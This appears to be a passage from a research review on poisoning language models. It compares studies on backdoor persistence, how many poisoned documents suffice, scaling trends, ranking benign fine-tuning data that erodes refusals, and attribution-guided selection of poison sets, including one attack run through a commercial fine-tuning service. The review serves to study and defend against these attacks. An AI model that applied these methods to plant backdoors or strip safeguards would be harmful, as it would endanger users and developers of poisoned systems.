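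Further training on clean data can still weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30 per cent. Similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. However, these examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know the behaviour could not target it so precisely. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

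### A backdoor that has to survive more training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attempted a much harder attack, getting an agent to run a command that downloads and executes a script from an attacker's server. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. This later training included fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

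One trigger they tested was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, and the other was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. The table gives average success rates over three training runs for the stronger of the two kinds of poisoned document they tried.

| Trigger | Parameters | Success in any of 32 samples | Success per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
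| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues report a headline success rate of 92.7 per cent. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared in at least one output. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is a fair way to estimate the danger, but the result can't be compared with success rates based on one answer per prompt. The closest comparable figure is 50.9 per cent.

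The two columns also show that the backdoor's successes cluster on certain prompts and in certain training runs. If every sample had the same chance *p* of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 samples would be 1 − (1 − p)³². For the rare string in the largest model, *p* is 1.8 per cent and the formula gives 44 per cent, but only 10.5 per cent of prompts set off the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts.

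This took far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor did. Hu and colleagues report that 0.01 per cent of their data was 50,000 documents, so 0.1 per cent was about 500,000. With 250 poisoned documents, the agents never produced the command at any of the three sizes.

### Count or percentage?

It would be easy to conclude from this that Souly and colleagues were wrong about counts, but the main experiment by Hu and colleagues can't settle the question. Every model trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so count and percentage never varied separately. Some of their smaller experiments are more informative. They put 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger into datasets of different sizes, one training run each:

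| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Success in any of 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their percentage of the training data predicts these results. The number is the same in every row, and the highest percentage gave the lowest success rate. Much of the variation may be chance, since in another pair of single runs 2,500 documents did slightly better than 50,000. So far, there is good evidence that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for simple behaviours tested soon after poisoning, but it is an open question whether this holds for complicated behaviours that have to survive later training.

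Many other results could be explained by either the share or the number of poisoned examples. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which studies poisoning in models that write out their reasoning, reports that the success rate rose from zero to over 80 per cent as the poisoned share rose to 2 per cent. But in a dataset of fixed size, doubling the share also doubles the number, so results like this can't show which of them mattered.

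Percentage may be the better measure when the aim is to make a model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found that it roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and on how long it trains. If *a* were 2, the value they derive for a model whose loss changes smoothly with ε, halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. The contrast with backdoors makes sense. Corrupted text without a trigger competes directly with clean text over how the model should write, so more clean text should dilute it.

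These figures count only the poisoned examples that reach the training data. Developers filter what they collect from the web, so an attacker who needs 250 documents in the final dataset may have to post many more. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for ignoring this filtering. They developed a method to estimate how much planted text gets through, and concluded that poisoning through public discussion pages is feasible.

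### Are larger models easier to poison?

Larger models are mostly easier to poison, though there are exceptions. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on fine-tuning. They tested 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, up to 2 per cent of which trained the model to answer harmful requests, show political bias, or write insecure code under a certain condition. They estimated how much the unwanted behaviour increased with the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between series.

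For harmful requests the coefficient was 0.063. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large became about 0.15 points more harmful on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was smaller but statistically significant for political bias. For insecure code it was also positive, but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger versions instead learned less of the unwanted behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest version may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

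Hu and colleagues also found higher success rates in larger models, but Wan and colleagues got mixed results. On their classification tasks, the model with 3 billion parameters was more than twice as vulnerable as the one with 770 million. When they tried to disrupt answers on all kinds of tasks, however, the poison lowered scores by 36.9 points in the smallest model and by 25 in the largest.

These findings are compatible with a constant count of poisoned examples. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, whereas Souly and colleagues increased the data with model size. If larger models learn faster from each poisoned example and extra clean data dilutes the poison a little, the two effects could roughly cancel out. It is unclear whether larger models are specifically worse at resisting poison or simply learn everything faster. Bowen and colleagues propose checking whether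 the trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour.

### How much room is left for selection

Careful selection can barely raise the success rate of simple backdoors, because unselected examples already bring it near its maximum. It might, however, reduce the number of examples needed. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so a good selection method might make 100 enough. That would rarely matter to someone who posts text on the web, since anyone who can plant 100 documents can probably plant 250.

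A fine-tuning customer supplies the whole dataset, so they have even less reason to limit the number of poisoned examples, unless the provider screens the data. Suppose a filter has a 5 per cent chance of catching each poisoned example, independently of the others. Its chance of catching at least one would be 92 per cent in a dataset with 50 poisoned examples, but only 64 per cent in a dataset with 20. Using fewer poisoned examples would therefore help the attacker if the provider rejects the whole dataset after one detection.

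Careful selection has much more room to improve results for difficult behaviours. The rare-string backdoor worked on about one prompt in ten after half a million documents, so a method that found the most effective documents could in theory help a great deal. But it would have to predict which documents still have an effect after several later stages of training, and the attacker knows nothing about those stages.

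Wan and colleagues compared examples chosen by their score with random ones, using 100 poisoned examples each time. On tasks such as detecting toxic comments, the chosen examples caused the model to misclassify 70.7 per cent of test passages, against 37.7 per cent for random ones. On judging whether reviews were favourable, random examples caused more errors, with 83.8 per cent against 69.2. Differences of this size are hard to interpret without repeated runs. Hu and colleagues' three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent, although only the random seed differed. Poison sets of equal size can also vary in strength, so a fair test of selection should compare the chosen set with many random ones.

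## Can rankings find ordinary data that weakens a model's safeguards?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked whether a small part of the data causes most of this effect, and whether someone could find that part before training. Much of the later work extends or challenges their paper.

The researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, and two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. They removed openly harmful examples, then ranked the rest by similarity to a small set of harmful questions with harmful answers, using activations for one ranking and gradients for the other. They fine-tuned the model on the top 100 examples of each ranking and gave it 520 harmful requests. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The attack success rate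 is the share of answers rated 5, and it was zero before fine-tuning. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% ± 8.6 | 8.2% ± 5.0 |
| Top 100 by activations | 71.0% ± 2.0 | 31.8% ± 6.0 |
| Top 100 by gradients | 66.5% ± 5.5 | 53.3% ± 17.4 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% ± 9.2 | 44.8% ± 8.2 |

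On Alpaca, training on the 100 examples ranked highest by activations led to more than five times as many harmful answers as training on 100 random examples, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. Those top 100 also led to more harmful answers than the whole dataset, but this comparison is rough because He and colleagues used different training settings for the whole dataset. The top 100 also led to more harmful answers than 100 openly harmful examples, which produced a rate of 65.8 per cent. But on a simpler measure, which counts every answer without a refusal phrase, these two sets were practically equal, at 94.6 and 95.3 per cent.

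On Dolly, the gradient ranking did better than the activation ranking by 21.5 points, but its results varied a lot from run to run. The difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real. On Alpaca, the activation ranking did better by 4.5 points, which may be chance.

### Why similarity to harmful examples was not enough

The gradient ranking in the table also used a second reference set, which paired the same harmful questions with refusals. Without this set, the examples ranked as safest did at least as much damage as those ranked as most harmful. On Dolly, the 100 examples most similar to the harmful ones gave an attack success rate of only 4.9 per cent, below the rate for random examples, while the 100 least similar gave 47.9 per cent. On Alpaca, the figures were 46.6 and 53.1 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

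He and colleagues suspected that other factors were distorting the similarity scores but did not identify them. Their solution suggests an explanation. The final score for an example *z* is

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_refuse

where g(z) is the gradient on the example, g_harm is the average gradient on the harmful answers and g_refuse is the average gradient on the refusals. Both reference sets contain the same questions, so their gradients probably have a lot in common. A harmless example can align with that common part without making the model any more willing to help with a harmful request. Subtracting one similarity from the other removes the common part.

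Suppose one example has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful answers and 0.28 to the refusals, and another has similarities of 0.10 and −0.10. A ranking based only on the harmful answers puts the first example higher. But the first example pushes the model towards refusals almost as strongly as towards harmful answers, so its final score is 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the second.

When the ranking used both reference sets, the bottom 100 examples gave an attack success rate of 3.8 per cent on Alpaca and 17.5 per cent on Dolly. The Dolly rate is above the 8.2 per cent for random examples, so even this ranking may have been partly wrong.

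### Ranking without harmful examples

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked harmless examples without using harmful reference examples. They ranked by self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss. They reasoned that harmful content is unusual for a model with safety training, so the most unusual harmless examples might push the model in a similar direction.

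Guan and colleagues' first ranking strongly favoured short answers. More than 90 per cent of the top examples had exceptionally short answers, and models trained on them gave very short replies. One likely reason is that the loss on an answer is often an average over its tokens. The gradients of different tokens partly cancel out in a long answer, but much less in a very short one, which therefore has a larger gradient and higher self-influence. He and colleagues had noticed the same bias in their unadjusted gradients. Guan and colleagues corrected for length before their main experiments.

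In those experiments, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.18 before fine-tuning and changed little after training on 100 random examples (1.13 with Alpaca and 1.21 with Dolly). Training on the 100 examples with the highest corrected scores raised it to 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly. Examples selected by He and colleagues' ranking raised it to 3.52 and 3.40, and 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 3.55. With three runs each and standard deviations of up to 0.26, neither ranking was clearly better. So a ranking can find damaging examples without comparing them to harmful data.

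Guan and colleagues also objected to the design of such experiments. Fine-tuning on only 100 examples is unrealistic, because it teaches the model too little to be useful for a real task and people would soon stop using it. Their own results support this. On a general test of chat quality, the model's score fell from 5.40 to 3.85 after training on the selected Alpaca examples and to 3.48 after the Dolly ones. (Random examples did no better.)

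The objection is strongest when the attacker wants other people to adopt the model. A fine-tuning customer who wants harmful answers for personal use doesn't need anyone else to adopt it, though a worse model would also give them worse answers. Guan and colleagues also mixed selected examples into a larger ordinary dataset, which is closer to how data poisoning would work in practice. They found that the model still became more harmful than with random examples alone.

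### How much damage does unranked data do?

A ranking is useful to an attacker only if the examples it selects do much more damage than random ones. Guo, Chen and colleagues questioned whether they do in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). They tested the theory that the damage comes from gradient conflict, meaning examples whose gradients oppose the model's safety training. If gradient conflict fully explained the damage, training on the examples with the least conflict should leave refusals intact.

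They fine-tuned the standard Llama 3.1 8B and two versions that they had first given extra training in refusing, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Each fine-tuning run used 100 Alpaca examples, either random ones or those with the least conflict according to one of two earlier rankings. The attack success rates are averages of two runs.

| Version of the model | Random 100 | Least conflict, ranking based on He and colleagues | Least conflict, ranking by Guan and colleagues |
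|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Even the least-conflict examples left the attack success rate above 52 per cent in every case. Those chosen by the first ranking did 9 to 29 points less damage than random examples, but those chosen by the second did more damage than random examples in one of the three cases. Guo and colleagues conclude that the damage can occur without gradient conflict, though conflict affects how severe it is.

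Guo and colleagues describe their version of the first ranking as comparing examples only with harmful data. That version had failed in the original experiments, where the bottom 100 Alpaca examples gave 53.1 per cent, close to the new figures. With refusals as a second reference set, the bottom 100 had given 3.8 per cent. The new experiment therefore shows that random harmless data can do severe damage, but a better ranking might still have found 100 examples that did almost no damage.

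The random examples also had a far higher success rate here than the 13.0 per cent that He and colleagues reported, although both groups used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. Guo and colleagues used a newer model and different test requests, and they counted any answer that their judge called unsafe as a success, not just the most harmful ones. Selection couldn't add much because random data already succeeded three times out of four.

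The damage also depends heavily on the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With LoRA, the standard model's rate fell from 6.2 to 2.4 per cent after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, but was 44.8 per cent after 5,000. A fine-tuning service usually chooses the training method, so its customers have limited control over how much damage a small dataset can do.

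In the largest survey of unranked data, Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned models (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, November 2026). In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while another dataset did so in only one of the seven models.

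Chance also had a large effect. Between runs that used the same model and dataset but different random seeds, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A ranking that beats random selection by 10 or 20 points in a single run may therefore be no better than chance. The gaps of more than 50 points in the first experiments are too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

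### What harmless data changes in the model

Cao and colleagues used probes to test whether a model that has lost its refusals still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained each probe on an original model to separate the two kinds of request, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests.

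The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins. Cao and colleagues measured how well the probe separated the two kinds of request at that position by dividing the difference between their average scores by the spread of the scores. In the models whose refusals had weakened, this separation fell to a median of 38 per cent of its original value, compared with 87 per cent in the other models. Models with larger increases in harmful compliance tended to retain less separation (a rank correlation of −0.87).

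Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing activations directly. They copied final-layer activations from the original model, which refused harmful requests, into its fine-tuned version at the point where the answer starts. This restored 96.9 per cent of the original model's preference for refusing over complying. After an attack with 100 examples, training on only 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero.

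A fine-tuned model can still recognise a harmful request, but recognising it leads less reliably to a refusal. This helps explain why a text filter can miss the training examples that caused the change. An answer about gardening contains nothing harmful, but training on it may still make the model slightly more likely to answer any request.

### Do the selections work on other models?

An attacker who can't inspect the target model has to rank the data using a proxy model. Luxi He and colleagues chose Alpaca examples using Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned three other models on them.

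| Model fine-tuned | Random 100 | Top 100 by activations | Top 100 by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The selections carried over to other models, but less well to those less like the proxy. The activation ranking's advantage over random examples fell from 58 points on the proxy to 43 on its larger sibling, 31 on the next generation and 15 on Google's Gemma. It fell partly because random examples did more damage to the other models.

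Wang, Hu and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), when they fine-tuned three newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the top 100 Alpaca examples from the 2024 paper. They rated the models' answers to three sets of harmful requests on a harm scale from 1 to 5. Compared with ordinary Alpaca data, the top 100 raised the average by at most 0.55 points, and in one case the average was slightly lower. On the 520 requests that He and colleagues had used, the three models averaged 1.20, 1.59 and 1.04. In the original experiment, an average of 1.6 corresponded to an attack success rate of 13.0 per cent, which was the level for random examples.

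This may be because the 2024 selection was specific to older models, or because the training settings differed. Either way, someone who reused the published selection on a recent model could easily gain very little.

Wang and colleagues argue that the danger of a dataset depends on how training on it changes the model's behaviour, not only on whether its content is harmful. Their own dataset raised the average on the same requests to between 2.08 and 2.82, compared with more than 4.5 for openly harmful data. But they made this dataset by altering harmless examples, so the result doesn't show how well a ranking can find damaging examples that already exist.

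### Gradients or activations?

He and colleagues concluded that gradients were the more reliable guide. They gave the most weight to a third public dataset, on which the activation ranking's top 100 examples gave a lower attack success rate (18.3 per cent) than its bottom 100 (47.3 per cent). The gradient ranking put the examples in the right order, with 53.4 per cent for the top 100 and 19.4 per cent for the bottom 100. However, random examples gave 41.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 17.5, so the gradient ranking's top 100 may have been little more harmful than a random selection.

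Newer results favour rankings based on activations. In *DataShield* (June 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built a filter that uses the direction between refusal and compliance in a model's activations to find and remove examples likely to weaken refusals. To check the scores, they fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 highest-ranked and the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples, and did the same for several older methods. The table compares their ranking with the gradient ranking from the 2024 paper on one set of harmful requests.

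| Model and dataset | Random | Gradients, top | Gradients, bottom | Activations, top | Activations, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 36.8% | 51.3% | 30.0% | 63.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 37.0% | 79.3% | 55.5% | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 26.3% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 47.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 21.5% | 75.8% | 31.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, Alpaca | 26.3% | 37.3% | 12.3% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
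| Qwen 2.5, Dolly | 26.8% | 72.5% | 46.5% | 83.5% | 10.2% |

The activation ranking did better at both ends in all six cases. The gradient ranking's top examples were more damaging than random ones every time, but on Dolly, so were its bottom 1,000. The near-zero rates in the last column show that some large sets of ordinary examples leave refusals intact, at least with LoRA, the method Zhang and colleagues used. These rates are the best evidence against the idea that all fine-tuning data is about equally risky.

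These results call for caution, partly because Zhang and colleagues were comparing their own method with its competitors. For another competitor, SEAL, they report almost identical results for the top and bottom sets, which looks like a copying error. The top set chosen by Llama Guard, a classifier that reads only the text, also beat the gradient ranking's top set in four of the six cases, although Llama Guard also judged the answers. If a text classifier can rank this data as well as gradients can, the gradients may add little information about cause and effect.

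The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. In the 2024 experiments, the gradient ranking compared each example with both harmful answers and refusals, while the activation ranking used only harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues use activations but also contrast compliance with refusal. Including this contrast may matter more than the choice between gradients and activations, but neither paper tested the two separately.

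Gradient-based methods may still be better for some kinds of data. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that they do best when the training data is very different from the situations in which the bad behaviour appears. One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Insecure code and cruel advice have little in common on the surface, so comparing activations picks up less. The choice of gradient method also matters. When Reddy and colleagues used rankings to filter out data, their own method worked better than the one from 2024.

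### Persona vectors and predictions before training

Simple probe scores don't account for how the model already behaves. Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, partly solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a persona vector as the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a character trait and when it doesn't. The vector can be computed automatically from only a written description of the trait.

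To screen training data, a developer measures how far each example would pull the model along this vector, *v*:

projection difference = (a_example − a_model) · v

a_example is the model's activations on the training answer, and a_model is its activations on the answer it would have given itself. If the training answer measures 2.5 along the vector for rudeness and the model's own answer measures 0.4, the difference is 2.1. If the model's own answer also measures 2.5, the difference is zero, because the training answer is no ruder than what the model would already say. According to the textbook, this screening catches examples that filters based on language models miss. The DataShield score works the same way, with compliance as the trait.

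Like other probe scores, the projection difference doesn't estimate what training will do, and it can't tell whether two high-scoring examples are redundant.

In *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to predict the effect of a whole dataset. They averaged the model's activations over the dataset, added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and observed how its answers changed. This took about 450 seconds on a model with 14 billion parameters, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning it. The datasets never mentioned the preference they were meant to instil. The table shows how often the model named each subject as its favourite.

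| Subject | Before | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two of the predictions were close. Another had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the prediction for New York was completely wrong. The method also predicted that one set of harmless instructions would raise the share of unsafe answers from 40.8 to 52.1 per cent, but the true figure was 44.9. These results may overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best. They left the scoring of individual examples to future work, so the method can flag a risky dataset but can't yet rank the examples in it.

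To validate a filter, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples, which is the same experiment an attacker would run. The results show that ranking data along an activation direction can find ordinary examples that do far more damage than a random sample. None of this work presents persona vectors or probes as a way to choose poisoned examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses attribution to control how strongly a model picks up emergent misalignment.

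Customers of a closed fine-tuning service would have to compute any of these scores on a proxy model. Researchers have tested only one activation ranking this way, the simpler one from 2024, and its advantage shrank as the target model became less like the proxy. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer for their scores separately for each model, so their much stronger results apply to someone who can inspect the model they want to change.

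## Do attribution scores pick stronger poison sets?

Experiments that rank harmless data are only an indirect test of whether attribution could help an attacker. In September 2026, Muhamed and colleagues published the most thorough direct test, in which every candidate example was already poisoned. They found that the choice of examples matters a great deal, but attribution scores are an unreliable way to choose them.

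### How much the choice matters

The main experiments planted three backdoors in Llama 3 8B. When the trigger was present, the first made the model refuse ordinary requests, the second made it output a destructive command instead of an answer, and the third made it agree to harmful requests. For each backdoor, Muhamed and colleagues fixed the model, the clean data, the trigger, the planted behaviour and the number of poisoned examples. They varied only which examples, from a pool of 800 or 900, went into the poison set. Across the three backdoors, the attack success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on that choice.

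A deliberate search produced the top of this range, and random draws rarely get near it. In the refusal setting, 82 per cent of random sets had a success rate of zero. The average success rate was 4 per cent, and the best of 1,500 random sets reached 39 per cent. In a separate test, the backdoor was meant to make a shopping agent buy one expensive product. Of 750 random pairs of poisoned examples, at least half never worked, but one in twenty succeeded more than 66 per cent of the time and the best pair reached 84 per cent. A developer who tried a handful of random poison sets and saw them all fail could easily and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

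By contrast, *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning during fine-tuning, reports standard deviations of only 0.8 to 5.6 points across three data seeds. However, each figure is an average over four kinds of planted bias, which smooths out differences, and three seeds are too few to reveal rare strong sets.

Muhamed and colleagues also chose conditions in which selection would make a difference. They used the smallest poison sets that had shown more than trivial success in earlier tests, which meant two to five examples in the small-scale experiments. With many more examples, most sets would probably work, as unselected sets did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The results therefore show how much selection helps near the point where a backdoor begins to work.

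### Ten trial runs against 1,500

In each setting, Muhamed and colleagues tested between 14 and 19 scores, most based on gradients. They added up the scores of the examples in each possible set, did trial runs on the ten sets with the highest totals, and kept the best. Their own method trains a model on past trial runs to predict how strong an untried poison set will be, then uses the predictions to choose the next few sets to try.

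The table shows attack success rates on test inputs that played no part in the selection.

| Method | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine similarity | 10 | 25% | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| Gradient dot product | 10 | 19% | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| Influence function | 10 | 38% | 52% | 0% | 30% |
| TRAK | 10 | 37% | 57% | 0% | 31% |
| TRAK with activation similarity | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
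| TRAK with activation similarity | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Random, average set | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Random, best set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Learned search | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

In the paper's headline result, the learned search beat the best influence method in each setting by an average of 30 points. But the learned search had 1,500 trial runs, while the influence methods had ten. The gap shrank to 21 points when the strongest overall ranking, which combined TRAK with activation similarity, also had 1,500 runs.

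With 1,500 runs each, the ranking and random search both averaged 56 per cent across the three settings, so an attacker able to do that many runs would have done equally well on average without attribution. The ranking was 19 points ahead of random search in the refusal setting, but 8 and 11 points behind in the other two.

This comparison may be slightly unfair to attribution, because only the combined ranking had the extra runs. With ten runs, other scores had done better than it in two of the settings. For example, another version of TRAK reached 41 per cent on harmful requests, as much as the combined ranking reached with 1,500 runs. With more runs, that version might have overtaken random search.

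Attribution should be most useful to someone who can do only a few trial runs. Muhamed and colleagues tested this in a full-scale version of the experiments, with more clean data, longer training and larger poison sets. The best of ten random sets averaged 34 per cent. With ten runs, only one of nine scoring methods did better, at 38 per cent, and the others averaged between 4 and 32 per cent.

The learned search averaged 69 per cent at full scale. It needed only about ten full-scale runs because it had learned from 1,500 small-scale ones. Random search with the same total computing time, enough for 120 full-scale runs, averaged 52 per cent. So learning from past runs helped, though less than the headline result suggests.

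Attribution did clearly help in some cases. On harmful requests at full scale, one version of TRAK reached 56 per cent with ten runs. Random search reached 48 per cent with 120 runs, and the learned search 58 per cent. In a much smaller model, with 360 million parameters, TRAK reached 36 per cent with ten runs and 54 per cent with 1,500, while random search levelled off at about 45 per cent. (The learned search reached 68 per cent after about 370 runs.)

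These successes are hard to use because they don't carry over between settings. At small scale, TRAK's selection scored zero on harmful requests, while the average random set scored 28 per cent. Without trial runs, an attacker could not tell whether a ranking had picked a strong set or a useless one.

### Why the top-ranked examples can make a weak set

One reason is that the scores are inaccurate for individual examples. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model with each poisoned example separately and compared the results with TRAK's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for the command and −0.17 for harmful requests. TRAK's top-ranked example was never the best one. Its top 100 contained 25 of the 100 best examples for refusal, 19 for the command and 3 for harmful requests. A random 100 would contain about 11 to 13, so the ranking for harmful requests was worse than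 chance. Muhamed and colleagues suggest this is partly because TRAK calculates its scores at a single checkpoint, while fine-tuning goes through the data many times and changes the model along the way.

Poisoned examples interact, so even perfect scores for single examples would not have solved the problem. In the refusal setting, Muhamed and colleagues built a set one example at a time, adding whichever helped most in trial runs. The success rate was zero with two examples, 33 per cent with three and 76 per cent with four.

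They treat such jumps as evidence that examples interact, but jumps alone don't prove it. A model gives the planted answer only once that answer is more likely than the alternatives. Even if each example made the answer steadily more likely without any interaction, the success rate would stay at zero and then rise sharply.

Two other comparisons are more convincing evidence that the effects don't simply add up. The four individually strongest examples reached only 49 per cent together, and four copies of the strongest one reached zero. If the effects added up, the four strongest would have been the strongest possible set of four different examples, and four copies of the best one would have done at least as well. The actual order was the reverse, which a threshold can't explain.

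The failed copies are an extreme case of redundancy. Each copy teaches the model the same thing, so the set may not teach it to respond to the trigger in other requests. Ranking examples individually also overlooks how they complement each other, so an example ranked near the bottom may be the best one to add to a particular set.

The same problem arises in ordinary statistics. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a straight line fitted to five points, where the task is to find the three points whose removal would change the slope most. The answer is the three leftmost points, whose removal makes the line flat, although none of them looks especially important alone. The point with the largest individual effect is not among them, so a method that picks that point first and never reconsiders can't find this set.

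*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) identifies the same two causes of failure in methods that build sets from influence scores: errors in the scores, and group effects that differ from the sum of the individual effects. Influence estimates can still be useful for groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues found that predicted and actual effects correlated well in several real datasets, but also showed that this need not hold in general.

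Attribution scores are easier to correct for redundancy than for complementarity. When Muhamed and colleagues lowered the scores of examples that resembled ones already chosen, TRAK's success rate in the full-scale refusal setting rose from 3–6 per cent to as much as 76 per cent, close to the learned search's 80 per cent. This is the paper's best result for attribution, but it came from the best of many combinations of penalty and pool size, and finding that combination required trial runs. In the command setting, the same correction reached only 49 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the learned search.

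### When a higher score means a weaker attack

TRAK selected weaker poison sets when Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the candidate pool for the 360-million-parameter model from 900 examples to 50,000, even though the larger pool included all the original examples. The selected sets had higher scores, but their attack success rate fell from 36 to 16 per cent. Random search did about equally well with both pools, so the larger pool was not of lower quality. The learned search improved from 60 to 68 per cent.

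The likely cause is over-optimisation. A search for the highest score also finds the examples whose scores are most inflated by error. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates are strong and score 10, while one ordinary candidate in 1,000 scores 12 by mistake. A pool of 900 then contains nine strong candidates and about one mis-scored candidate, so the top two will usually include at least one strong candidate. A pool of 50,000 contains about 50 mis-scored candidates, which all rank above the 500 strong ones, so the selected pair scores higher than before but is weaker.

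Redundancy may have made this worse, since a larger pool is also likely to contain more near-copies of whatever the score favours.

Muhamed and colleagues altered the text of poisoned examples to raise their TRAK scores, which roughly doubled in all three settings. The attack success rate rose from 38 to 69 per cent in the refusal setting but stayed between 9 and 13 per cent in the other two.

Over-optimisation also affects methods other than attribution. When Muhamed and colleagues searched too aggressively for sets that their learned model rated highly, predicted success rose but actual success sometimes fell below 10 per cent. They therefore used the predictions only to make a shortlist, and chose the final set by trial runs.

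### Without access to the model

Fine-tuning customers who can't compute a model's gradients can still do trial runs. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, which they accessed only through a commercial fine-tuning service. They planted the refusal backdoor and allowed the learned search 200 trial runs. It reached a success rate of 72 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the best of 200 random sets and 16 per cent for the average random set.

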